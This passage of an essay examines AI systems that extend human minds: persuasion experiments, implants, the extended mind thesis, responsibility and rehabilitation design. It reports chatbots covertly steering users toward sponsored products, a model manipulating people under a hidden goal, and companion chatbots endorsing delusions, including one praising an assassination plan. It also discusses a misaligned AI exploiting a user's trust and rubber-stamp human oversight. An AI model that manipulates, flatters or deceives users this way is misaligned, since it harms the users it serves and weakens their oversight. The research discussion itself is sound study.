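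If she checks everything, 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 slips through each day. If she checks a random fifth, 5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.2 slip through, or about 1,500 a year instead of 365. But checking everything takes 50 minutes a day at 30 seconds a check, and people use assistants to save time.

She would do better to choose which suggestions to check. If a fifth of the suggestions concern purchases, including four of the five bad ones, then checking only purchases takes ten minutes and lets through an average of 1.8 bad suggestions. To do this, she has to know where the assistant's aims are likely to differ from her own. The assumption that she catches 80% of the bad suggestions she checks is also too high if the assistant is good at persuasion.

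### Do assistants change people's minds?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The last column of the table gives the average percentage of the books participants named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias were scored as zero.

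| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

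Position on the screen had little effect, but persuasion had a large one. The labels may have had no effect, since the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be due to chance. Measured against the 20% expected by chance, hiding the persuasion halved its effect, which suggests that a company would lose some sales by hiding it. When the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, only 22% of people reported any bias. If the user in the earlier example caught bad suggestions at that rate, she would miss 3.9 of the 5 on average, even if she checked all 100.

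The harm in this experiment was small. People who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points after they learned about the sponsorship. The chatbot may have led many people to a book they were happy with, but the same method could be used to sell people an unsuitable pension.

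Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal, while others read one-sided cards on the same subject. On policy and investment, the model generally changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. It also made people more willing to sign a petition or to put bonus money into the investment strategy they had chosen. The results were weaker for supplements, where one version of the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

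In the policy discussions, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Filtering out every appeal to fear or guilt might therefore leave much of the persuasion intact.

Extenders that help people write could influence them before they have formed an opinion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The attitudes of people who had the assistant moved towards its position. According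 to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, they were unaware of the change, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the change.

Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. This finding may be compatible with the result for writing assistants. Someone in an argument can discount what the other side says, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI tend to stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and build on what the AI offers. A warning may do little for a writer who never thinks of what she would otherwise have said.

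None of these experiments involved people who had relied on the same assistant for years. A long-term user might learn its habits, as the user of the interactive translator does. But she would also have more reason to trust it, and it would have far more information about what persuades her. It is unclear which would matter more.

### When a chatbot agrees with a delusion

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. For weeks he had discussed the plan with Sarai, his AI companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan wise. Doctors judged that he was psychotic.

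The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that Chail's delusion did not develop in his head alone. Sarai was a tool for recording and working out his ideas, as a diary might have been, but it was also a companion that agreed with him. People normally test their sense of what is real against other people's reactions, and a friend would probably have been alarmed. Sarai's agreement may have made a private belief feel like a fact that someone else accepted.

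Osler goes further and suggests that Sarai's support may help explain why Chail acted on his delusions, since psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't. She acknowledges that this is speculative. Chail was also hearing voices, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. Her more modest claim, that a chatbot can help sustain and elaborate a delusion, is easier to accept.

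Sharma and colleagues found examples of this in the 1.5 million Claude conversations they analyzed. In some, the chatbot endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and some users later acted on conspiracy theories it had supported. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. That is reassuring about a typical conversation, but less so about a person's risk over time, since someone who has 20 conversations a day has 7,300 a year.

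Better fact-checking would help only partly, because a chatbot usually has no way to check what users say about their own lives. In Osler's example, she asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and offers advice. People with dementia sometimes come to believe that a relative is stealing from them. If Helen told her glasses that her daughter had taken her jewellery, an agreeable assistant might help her list the missing pieces. It would do better to help her look for them, or to suggest that she talk to someone else she trusts.

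### Whose action is it?

A person can reread a chatbot's advice, but brain stimulation leaves no message to look back at, and people can be wrong about where their actions came from. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes what happens when doctors, during brain surgery, stimulate areas that control movement. Stimulating the supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare movements, can produce an urge to move, or a movement that patients regard as their own. Stimulating the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, can produce a movement that feels imposed from outside.

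Closed-loop stimulators raise a further worry because they may change the current before the patient has felt anything. With older devices, adjustments depend on the patient's account of how they feel (Lavazza, 2018, *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*). In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought that people might mind a device that adjusts their mood more than one that adjusts a tremor, because mood is closer to who they are. The researchers were imagining how patients might feel, so their views are weak evidence of how patients do feel.

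An implant can affect someone's sense of control without stimulating the brain. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants, like Leggett's and Galvin's, used AI to warn them of seizures. Four felt more confident or in control. One of them said of the device, "it became me", and felt that nothing could stop her. A fifth patient, who had never thought of herself as epileptic, became depressed when her device kept beeping and said she had no control over what she was going to do. The sixth ignored the warnings. Gilbert and colleagues do not generalise from such a small group.

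Researchers disagree about how often brain stimulation itself changes people. Some patients have said they felt like a machine or had lost their true self. But the literature contains much more opinion than evidence. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 texts, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 had original quantitative data.

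Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, criticise earlier studies for relying on small groups and on patients' memories of what they were like before surgery. Before surgery, they asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. Patients and their care partners rated these characteristics before surgery and twice in the following year. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 4 had a marked fall in at least one characteristic after six months, and 23 had a marked rise. Care partners' ratings gave similar numbers, 4 and 21.

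This is the best evidence here that unwanted change is uncommon, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change the stimulation caused. It also did not measure whether patients felt that their actions were their own. Someone might be as kind and funny as before and still wonder whether a sudden decision came from them or the device.

A change in personality may also be what the patient wanted. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such a change can be part of recovery when the illness affects how people think and behave. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, a study of six patients and five caregivers, the patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness. One participant in *Parkinson's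 Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

### Keeping intruders out

Makers have recalled pacemakers and insulin pumps over security weaknesses that could have let an outsider change their settings. A software update fixed some devices, but others had to be replaced. Erler and Müller point out that someone who hacked a brain implant might steal data, take over a device that the implant controls, or alter the stimulation. Altered stimulation would be the hardest for a patient to recognise, since they could mistake its effects for an ordinary change in how they feel.

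Closing off all outside access would create other dangers. The maker needs a way to send security fixes, and an emergency doctor may need to switch off a stimulator whose owner is unconscious. Each access route must also be secured against intruders. It makes sense for an implant to have fixed limits on its current that no remote command can override, so that an intruder could do less harm.

### Staying in control by merging

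Some people hope that joining humans more closely to AI will keep humans in control. Erler and Müller summarise Elon Musk's case for Neuralink as the claim that advancing AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company whose name reflects a similar ambition. "Cyborgism", a proposal from AI safety researchers, needs no implant. A person works closely with a language model, which supplies ideas and text while the person chooses the goals and the next steps.

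The argument has some force. If people with AI do better work than people without it, nobody will stay in charge for long by refusing to use it. A person who works closely with a system may also notice problems that a distant supervisor would miss. Another advantage of cyborgism is that it doesn't require giving the AI long-term goals of its own.

But a faster connection does little to speed up human judgment. Suppose a decision takes a person 60 seconds to think through and 5 seconds to type. An implant that made the typing instantaneous would save less than 8% of the total time, and today's best cursor implants only roughly match an able-bodied person with a mouse. If the AI could make the same decision in one second, a company with competitors would be tempted to give the person less time to think.

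That can leave a person in charge only in name. Someone who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. At 10,000 actions, they have less than three seconds, which leaves no time to do anything but agree. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, while the AI distorts the values in their work, a growing share of important work could gradually diverge from what people want, even with a human on every team.

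Merging with a person also gives a system with the wrong goals the use of that person's passwords, authority and colleagues' trust, which it would otherwise have to get for itself. A standalone AI agent would need account access to move a company's money, but an extender that has learned which arguments persuade the finance director only needs her to agree. If she makes the transfer, the bank sees an ordinary instruction from an authorized person.

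So merging is a poor substitute for making AI trustworthy. A closer connection gives the human more influence over the AI, but it also gives an AI with the wrong aims more influence over the human. The hope is more reasonable when the system has no long-term aims and the user has time to think, which is closer to cyborgism than to Musk's vision. Even then, the system might steer its user, because a short instruction from someone else was enough to make the chatbots in the book experiment do so.

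Hernández-Orallo and Vold raise a related problem for rules that apply only to autonomous systems. If a government banned autonomous weapons, an army could put a soldier in the loop who fires whenever the system recommends it. Companies could do the same in jobs where the rules require a human, and the human might also take the blame. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call such people extended "zombies". If the soldier rarely rejects a recommendation, he may not really be deciding, but the recommendations may also be good. A better test would be to include some plainly wrong recommendations in an exercise and see whether he refuses them.

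## Is an extender part of the person's mind, and who answers for what the person does with it?

The extended mind thesis holds that things outside the brain can be part of a person's mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold build on it and regard an extender as part of its user's mind. A soldier who fires whenever a system recommends it seems to have left the decision to the system, but on this view the recommendation is also, in a sense, the soldier's own thought. They accept that people whom AI merely extends would plausibly remain responsible for what they do.

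### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in the mind takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They ask why the button's work should not count as thinking if the implant's does, since the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull.

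Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking were it inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. A woman called Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as the memory does for Inga.

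Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because it adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does. It would be like saying that Inga acts on beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto with an identical brain, who has written down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that he has a different belief, although nothing in his head is different.

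They do not think that every notebook is part of someone's mind. Otto's qualifies because of how he uses it:

- Constant presence: he rarely acts without consulting it when it might help.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Ready trust: he accepts what he finds without stopping to question it.

Clark and Chalmers mention a fourth feature, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. They are unsure whether this is necessary, since people might pick up some beliefs without noticing. If past acceptance is necessary, most of what Helen's glasses show her cannot be a belief of hers until she reads it, because she never entered it herself.

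### A cause or a part?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, contributors to the later collection *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), object that the thesis confuses what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. The kidneys couldn't filter blood if the heart didn't pump it through them, but that doesn't mean the heart filters blood. Similarly, even if Otto needs his notebook for almost everything he does, it may be only a tool that his mind uses.

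This is a strong objection to any argument that something is part of the mind just because it is closely coupled to it. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto would be less capable without his notebook, just as he would be without part of his brain, but that shows only that he depends on both. Their better argument is that the notebook does the same job as Inga's memory. Adams and Aizawa deny this too. They say that marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, while brain states have a meaning of their own. Clark has replied that someone who pictures a Venn diagram is surely thinking, even though the meaning of the overlapping circles is also a convention.

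The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that a notebook works differently from human memory. Someone who has learned that a friend's partner is called Anna will find it harder to remember that the new partner is called Ella, because the old name interferes. Otto just crosses out the old name in his notebook and writes the new one. People also remember things better when they have worked them out for themselves, whereas a notebook keeps every entry equally well. Rupert prefers the view, known as embedded cognition, that the mind stays in the head and makes heavy use of things around it.

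A defender could answer that such details don't matter, since a Martian with a very different sort of memory could still have beliefs. Mark Sprevak objects that far too much would then count as belief. A Martian might have been born with a store of information that it had never looked at, so if the standard has to cover Martians, even Clark and Chalmers's three conditions look too strict. Without them, someone who walked into a library would believe everything in its books. Together, Rupert's and Sprevak's objections make it hard to justify any standard that includes the notebook but excludes the library.

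Later defenders, including John Sutton and Menary, argue that the notebook and the brain do different jobs that complement each other, rather than the same job. Vold and Hernández-Orallo prefer this version for AI extenders, which handle information differently from brains and can do things no brain can. This version also avoids an oddity of the parity principle, under which a superhuman memory aid counts as part of the mind only if we first imagine a creature with such a memory in its head.

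Under this reply, the differences Rupert points out no longer count against the thesis. It does less to answer Adams and Aizawa, because a violin and a violinist also complement each other, and the violin isn't part of the violinist. Defenders therefore still have to say how closely a thing must fit its user, and they usually turn to dimensions of coupling like Heersmink's, which are matters of degree. Clark and Chalmers argue that people ought to use "belief" to cover Otto's notebook because this makes explanations simpler and more unified. They don't claim that people ordinarily use the word this way. To that extent, the dispute is about the most useful place to draw a line, which no experiment on Otto will settle.

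### Trusting an AI that can be wrong

Otto trusts his notebook without checking what it says, and for Clark and Chalmers this helps to make it part of his mind. Margondai and colleagues point out that this would be a bad way to treat a language model. They cite research from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was usually 80% to 100%, whether or not their answers were right. They also report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, although most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's. They think such teams fail mainly because people accept the AI's output without question. They conclude that a person who uses a language model well is consulting it, and that it does not extend their mind.

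Suppose two doctors have used the same diagnostic program every day for ten years. One accepts whatever it suggests, while the other checks each suggestion against the scan. If a person must readily trust an extender for it to be part of their mind, then the program is, strangely, part of the careless doctor's mind but not the careful one's.

One way to keep the condition is to require the kind of trust Inga has in her memory. She trusts it automatically, but not when something seems wrong. A vague memory feels vague, and if she were unsure of the street she would look it up. An extender could deserve the same kind of trust if it reliably marked its doubtful answers, but not if it displayed a wrong name as clearly as a right one. By this standard, a chatbot might be part of someone's mind for spelling but not for legal research. Helen's glasses are a harder case, because her illness may prevent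 her from noticing a warning that would be enough for Inga.

As AI systems become more accurate, it becomes more reasonable to trust them without checking, but they also need less input from their users. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that Chalmers, in a talk on language models, thought ChatGPT might work too independently to extend its user's mind. Vold has made a similar distinction. An AI agent that works alone for a day and returns a finished report is a poor candidate for being part of its user's mind, even if it never makes a mistake.

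Clark is more optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that building thinking systems out of brains and other resources is part of our basic nature. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, but only if the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. Someone could agree with him about Helen's glasses and still deny that a chatbot extends the mind of a person who opens it twice a week.

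In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model, rather than a person, can be extended. They built "Digital Andy", which connects a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's instructions. The model's answers depend on a store outside it, much as Otto's depend on his notebook, but Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. Their conclusion is about the model, not its users, but it suggests that even Clark, a founder of the extended mind thesis, does not think that looking things up in an outside store is enough to count as extension.

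Some joint work may fit neither description. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for creative work between what a person steers from within and what an outside resource extends. An example might be a writer who begins a sentence without knowing how it will end and accepts the ending that the AI offers, since she neither intended those words beforehand nor simply looked them up.

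### What dependence is enough to protect

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Others go much further. According to Clowes and colleagues, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos hold that deliberately destroying a phone that has become part of someone's mind could be as bad as attacking their brain. Heersmink, quoted by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, holds that an artefact's moral status rises with how much a person depends on it and how closely it is integrated with them. Vold and Hernández-Orallo say that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, altering an extender should be compared to altering a brain, so a maker would need informed consent to update it, discontinue it or look at its data.

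That rule would be hard to follow literally. Clowes and colleagues point out that a maker who finds a security hole may have a duty to close it quickly, and that an app which relies on online services may stop working if its user refuses an update. To treat its customers' minds with special care, a company would also have to find out which files played the right role in each customer's thinking, which it could do only by watching customers more closely. The thesis also allows one person to be part of another's mind. If Otto relied on Inga instead of his notebook, she would hardly need his consent to change her opinion.

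Most of these protections do not depend on the thesis. Nobody thinks that a wheelchair is part of its user's mind, but taking one from someone who cannot walk is a much worse wrong than taking a bicycle of the same value, because of what the person can no longer do. The same reasoning applies to most of what others might do to Helen's glasses.

| What someone does | If the glasses are only a tool | If they are part of her mind |
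|---|---|---|
| Breaks them | Wrong, because she can't manage safely without them | An attack on her, even if she has a spare pair |
| Secretly deletes a neighbour's name | Wrong, because it deceives her and may cost her a friend | The removal of one of her beliefs |
| Reads her records | Wrong, as reading her diary would be | Something close to reading her thoughts |
| Ends support without notice | Wrong, because the maker encouraged her to rely on them | Wrong without her consent, however long the notice |
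| Installs an urgent security fix | Acceptable, if it works and doesn't confuse her | Questionable without her consent, even if waiting puts her at risk |

The two views disagree most when she loses nothing, such as when a stranger smashes the glasses but an identical pair, with all her data, is ready in the next room. Calling this an attack on her mind seems an exaggeration. If there is no spare, smashing the glasses may be very serious because she depends on them. Her dependence also gives airport staff a reason to return the glasses quickly, or to let a companion stay with her while they check them.

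Clowes and colleagues note that those who accept the thesis think the other view overlooks a person's dignity and autonomy by treating an extender as mere property. But the other view doesn't have to treat it that way. We can hold that the glasses are an object and still judge the damage by how it affects Helen's life, not by what they cost.

Dependence on a tool is a reason to protect someone's access to it only when losing the tool would take away something the person has good reason to want. A gambler's dependence on a betting app, for example, is no reason to protect his access to it. The reason is stronger when a replacement is hard to find, and it applies with more force to those who invited the dependence. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, then wants to change it for millions of users but cannot afford to keep the old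 version running. Weighing total benefits might favour abandoning the early users, while a strict rule against interfering with their minds would forbid the change. If dependence is what matters, the company may go ahead, but it owes those users far more help with the change than it owes people who never relied on the app.

### The doctor and the diagnostic program

Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask who is responsible when a doctor who relies on a diagnostic extender makes a mistake, and how this compares with a mistake by a fully automatic system. They leave the question open, though they note that software licences usually make the user responsible.

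Clowes and colleagues suggest that the extended mind thesis could affect who is responsible for what a person does with an extender. They imagine Janet, a recruiter who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some candidates. If the system is only a tool, the blame seems to fall on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, so she seems responsible for them.

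Both conclusions are hasty. A doctor who misreads a scan because she is having a stroke is not to blame, although the fault is inside her head. A driver who crashes knowing that his brakes are failing is to blame, although the fault is in the car. We judge both people by what they knew or should have found out and what they could have done about it, and we can't learn that from the location of the fault.

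Suppose the program misses a tumour and marks a scan as clear, and a doctor relies on that result. If the program also displayed a warning that the image was blurred and she ignored it, she is plainly at fault. If there was no warning, and most doctors would have missed the tumour too, she is hardly to blame.

The hardest case is one in which the doctor misses a tumour she would have seen five years earlier, before she began to rely on the program. She may have done her best that day, so any fault lies in what happened earlier. If she knew that her skill was fading and had chances to practise, she shares the blame. If the hospital gave her three minutes per scan and no time to work without the program, it bears much of the blame. A maker that knew the program missed such tumours and said nothing is also to blame. More blame for one party doesn't have to mean less for another, whatever a court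 decides about who pays. A doctor who ignored a warning and a maker that said nothing are both at fault.

The people to question about a fully automatic system are those who built it, tested it and chose to use it. Adding a doctor changes this only if she has the time, information and skill to disagree with the system.

### Extenders that change whether someone can be responsible

Some people can't fairly be held responsible for certain actions, and an extender could change that. Telakivi and colleagues use three conditions for being a moral agent: the person must be able to choose freely, work out from moral reasons what they ought to do, and act on the answer. For each ability, they imagine one device that strengthens it and another that weakens it.

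| Ability | A device that adds to it | A device that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing freely | A shirt that helps Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder, to control her impulses | An assistant that plans Reko's days until he no longer feels in charge of them |
| Working out what to do | A helmet that shows Riku, who cannot read emotions, when he has upset someone | A memory aid that gives Jari vivid images of events that never happened |
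| Acting on the answer | A pump that raises Lisa's mood when depression stops her from doing what she has decided to do | A "moral enhancer" whose prompts leave Sari with no motivation of her own |

The devices are hypothetical, though the technology for many of them exists. Jari's is the most familiar, since a memory assistant that describes the past wrongly could affect someone like Helen in much the same way. She might accuse her daughter of something that never happened, and it would be unfair to blame Helen for the accusation.

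Telakivi and colleagues notice that people tend to judge the two columns differently. We readily say that Mari and her shirt together make a responsible agent, but we see Reko as an agent whom the technology holds back. The paper defends this difference by starting from the abilities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever supplies them as part of that agent. On this account, the shirt is part of Mari as an agent, while Reko's assistant remains outside him.

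But this makes the boundary of the person depend on a judgement about responsibility, so the boundary can't tell us who is responsible. It could also let Riku claim the helmet as part of himself when it helps him to be kind, and disown it when it misreads a face and he snaps at a colleague. It is simpler to ask what he could reasonably have expected. If he knows the helmet often mistakes tiredness for anger, he should ask his colleague whether she is angry before he reacts.

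Telakivi and colleagues add that judgements about cases like Reko's depend on whether he chose the device and knew the risks. That choice counts for less if his employer and his children's school expect everyone to use one.

### Credit for what someone does with an aid

Telakivi and colleagues also describe Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. Stopping himself used to take enormous effort, and his coach praised him when he managed it. Now a smartwatch detects the anxiety early and prompts him to calm down. He probably deserves less praise for each time he stays calm, because it takes less effort. But his teammates can now fairly expect him to behave well, and if he leaves the watch at home on purpose, he is more to blame for bullying them than before he had it. This is still a gain for Ilari, since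 people can hold him responsible for what he does.

At the other extreme, when the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in 2016, a man sat opposite Lee and placed the stones where the program's output indicated. AlphaGo won four games out of five. Nyholm argues that the man deserves no particular credit, because praise usually requires effort, talent, sacrifice or some other form of excellence. In an example from Clowes and colleagues, by contrast, an architect called Anna designs buildings with software. She has learned to use it skilfully and directs the work herself, so most of the credit for a good design goes to her. In both cases, we can decide who deserves credit by looking at what the person contributed, without first deciding where their mind ends.

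This also helps to decide who deserves credit in exams. In Vold and Hernández-Orallo's example, Helen's 10-year-old grandson, Lewis, has ADHD and wears a device that tracks his movements and gaze and keeps him on task with game-like scoring. He may use it in exams, and they argue that he deserves credit for his results because the device is part of his thinking. The conclusion seems right, but a better reason is that the device helps him to concentrate and he still does the sums. If it supplied the answers, he would deserve no credit for them, however long he had worn it. The thesis would also reward the wrong habits, because the student who relied on a chatbot most and questioned it least would have the best claim to use it in an exam.

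Whether to allow an aid in an exam also depends on whether the exam is meant to measure performance with the aid or without it. The philosopher Caroline King, whose work Vold and Hernández-Orallo discuss, imagines Dana, a woman with a learning disability who makes complex decisions as well as anyone when she can draw a Venn diagram. Testing her without a pencil would be as misleading as testing Drayson and Clark's patients without their notes and labels. A surgeon whose screen might fail halfway through an operation should pass a test both with and without it.

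Whether Lewis's use of the device is fair to the other pupils is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how much the device would help them. Suppose Lewis scores 45 without it and 70 with it, while his classmates average 68 without one and would average 70 with one. The device then mainly removes an obstacle that the others don't face. If they would average 93 with one, it would help them as much as it helps him, and a school that let only Lewis use one would be giving him an advantage in the exam as well as help with his ADHD.

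## How should an extender be designed, tested and withdrawn?

The first step is to decide whether the person needs an extender, since therapists can instead try to restore the lost ability or reteach a particular task. Vold and Hernández-Orallo borrow two terms for this choice from rehabilitation. A restorative strategy aims to get people doing a task as they would without an impairment, while a compensatory strategy helps them do it differently, usually with a tool.

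They warn that doctors who regard tools as second best may choose a less effective treatment, which is a fair concern. They also argue that a reliable, well-integrated extender can count as a genuine cure, but a cured patient doesn't relapse when a battery runs out, so the doctor's choice of strategy still matters.

### Restoring, teaching or extending

*Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) reviews treatments for memory problems after a stroke or other brain injury. It found little evidence that repetitive drills restore memory. In one study, people who had done drills said their memory was better, but they scored about the same on tests as people with no training. Computer programs that adapt to the patient can raise test scores, though there is little evidence that they help in daily life. Teaching specific facts or routines works better, but the benefit seldom carries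 over to anything else.

People with dementia may be able to relearn tasks too. Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues studied 161 people with mild to moderate dementia who lived at home (*Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia*, 2017). Each chose two tasks, such as laying a table or finding a bus connection, and had nine one-hour training sessions. They were better at the tasks 16 weeks after the study began and still better after 26 weeks, with two refresher sessions in between.

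The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the training. Raters also scored how closely people followed the therapist's method, so someone who managed a task in their own way would have scored badly at the start. Still, it is encouraging that people kept a gain for months during an illness that normally gets worse.

Teaching each task in the trial took four and a half hours, not counting refreshers, so teaching 20 tasks would take 90 hours at that rate. An extender can help with many tasks at once, but Gopi and colleagues point out that people need training to use memory aids well.

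The best choice depends partly on where the condition is heading:

- Recovering: in the months after a stroke, it makes sense to try restoring and teaching first. An extender can keep the person safe in the meantime, but it should give less help as the ability returns.
- Stable: teaching suits a few tasks that stay the same every day. An extender suits tasks that keep changing, such as keeping appointments.
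- Getting worse: there may be no way to restore the ability, and there is limited time to learn. The person could learn a few essential routines now and start using the extender while they can still get used to it.

One person may need different strategies for different tasks. *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* describes an app that people with dementia used to practise remembering faces and where things are. These are two of the tasks that Helen's glasses do for her, so makers of such glasses should compare them with teaching as well as with paper labels.

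### Giving the least help that works

A helper can start with a little help and add more, or start with full help and gradually take it away. COACH started with a mild reminder and became more specific. Therapists in one half of the dementia trial also added help gradually. They let the person try alone for ten minutes, then asked open questions, then summed up what the person had done and what the goal was, and finally gave an instruction.

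In the method of vanishing cues, a teacher shows a whole word, then removes a letter each time the learner gets it right. If the learner fails, the teacher adds letters back until the learner succeeds. Smart glasses could do this by labelling a kettle "KETTLE", then "KETTL", then "KETT", and so on until the wearer can name it without a label.

Therapists in the other half of the trial used errorless learning, in which they demonstrated each step and intervened as soon as they saw a mistake coming. The idea is that people with a poor memory may not recognise their mistakes, and so learn them along with the correct steps. But in this trial, people who learned by trial and error did just as well. Designers can therefore decide how much guessing to allow based on safety, for example by allowing more guessing about the name of a mug than about a gas tap, where a mistake could be dangerous.

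Someone also has to prepare the steps for each task. *The Use of an Errorless Learning Application to Support Re-Learning* involved people with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder. A Dutch network that specialises in the syndrome trained nurses and activity therapists in errorless learning. These carers then worked with a psychologist or researcher to divide tasks such as ironing and making coffee into small steps.

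Fading has to be reversible when an illness gets worse. Glasses might remove a letter from a word after three days of correct answers and restore the whole word after one failure. A schedule that only reduced help would suit a recovering patient, but it would give Helen less help each month as she needed more.

### Protecting a healthy user's skills

Liu and colleagues argue that AI systems should support people's long-term abilities, and that good collaborators know when not to help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests encouraging people to try first, delaying help, giving partial hints and prompting them to reflect. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and some people find ways around it.

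*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with a chatbot that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between problems, some of these chatbot users saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning.

The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half (odds ratio 1.51). If both rates started at 50%, requests for full answers would fall to 32% and success would rise to 60%. A points system that rewarded people for using less help had no detectable effect.

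Makers of chatbots could easily try this change, though the experiment does not show whether people would still pay attention to the feedback after a year. The feedback would be less useful for Helen, who might forget the message or find it upsetting. Her clinician could use the same information to decide which prompts to fade.

For tasks such as driving, software can adjust its help from moment to moment. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe a system that shares control of a car with a learner. For each situation, it estimates how much better the learner would do with help than without it. It treats a large difference as a sign that the learner has something to gain from practice there, steers them towards such situations and then helps less:

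software's share of control = α(1 − φ)

Here α is the software's usual share and φ is the estimated room for learning, from 0 to 1. If α is 0.8 and φ is 0.75, the software's share falls from 80% to 20%.

In a racing simulator, 30 students drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. Those who practised with this system improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. Students who practised alone improved even more, but had more than twice as many collisions. In a parking test with another 30 students, the system's advantage was clear mainly when students started from an unfamiliar angle.

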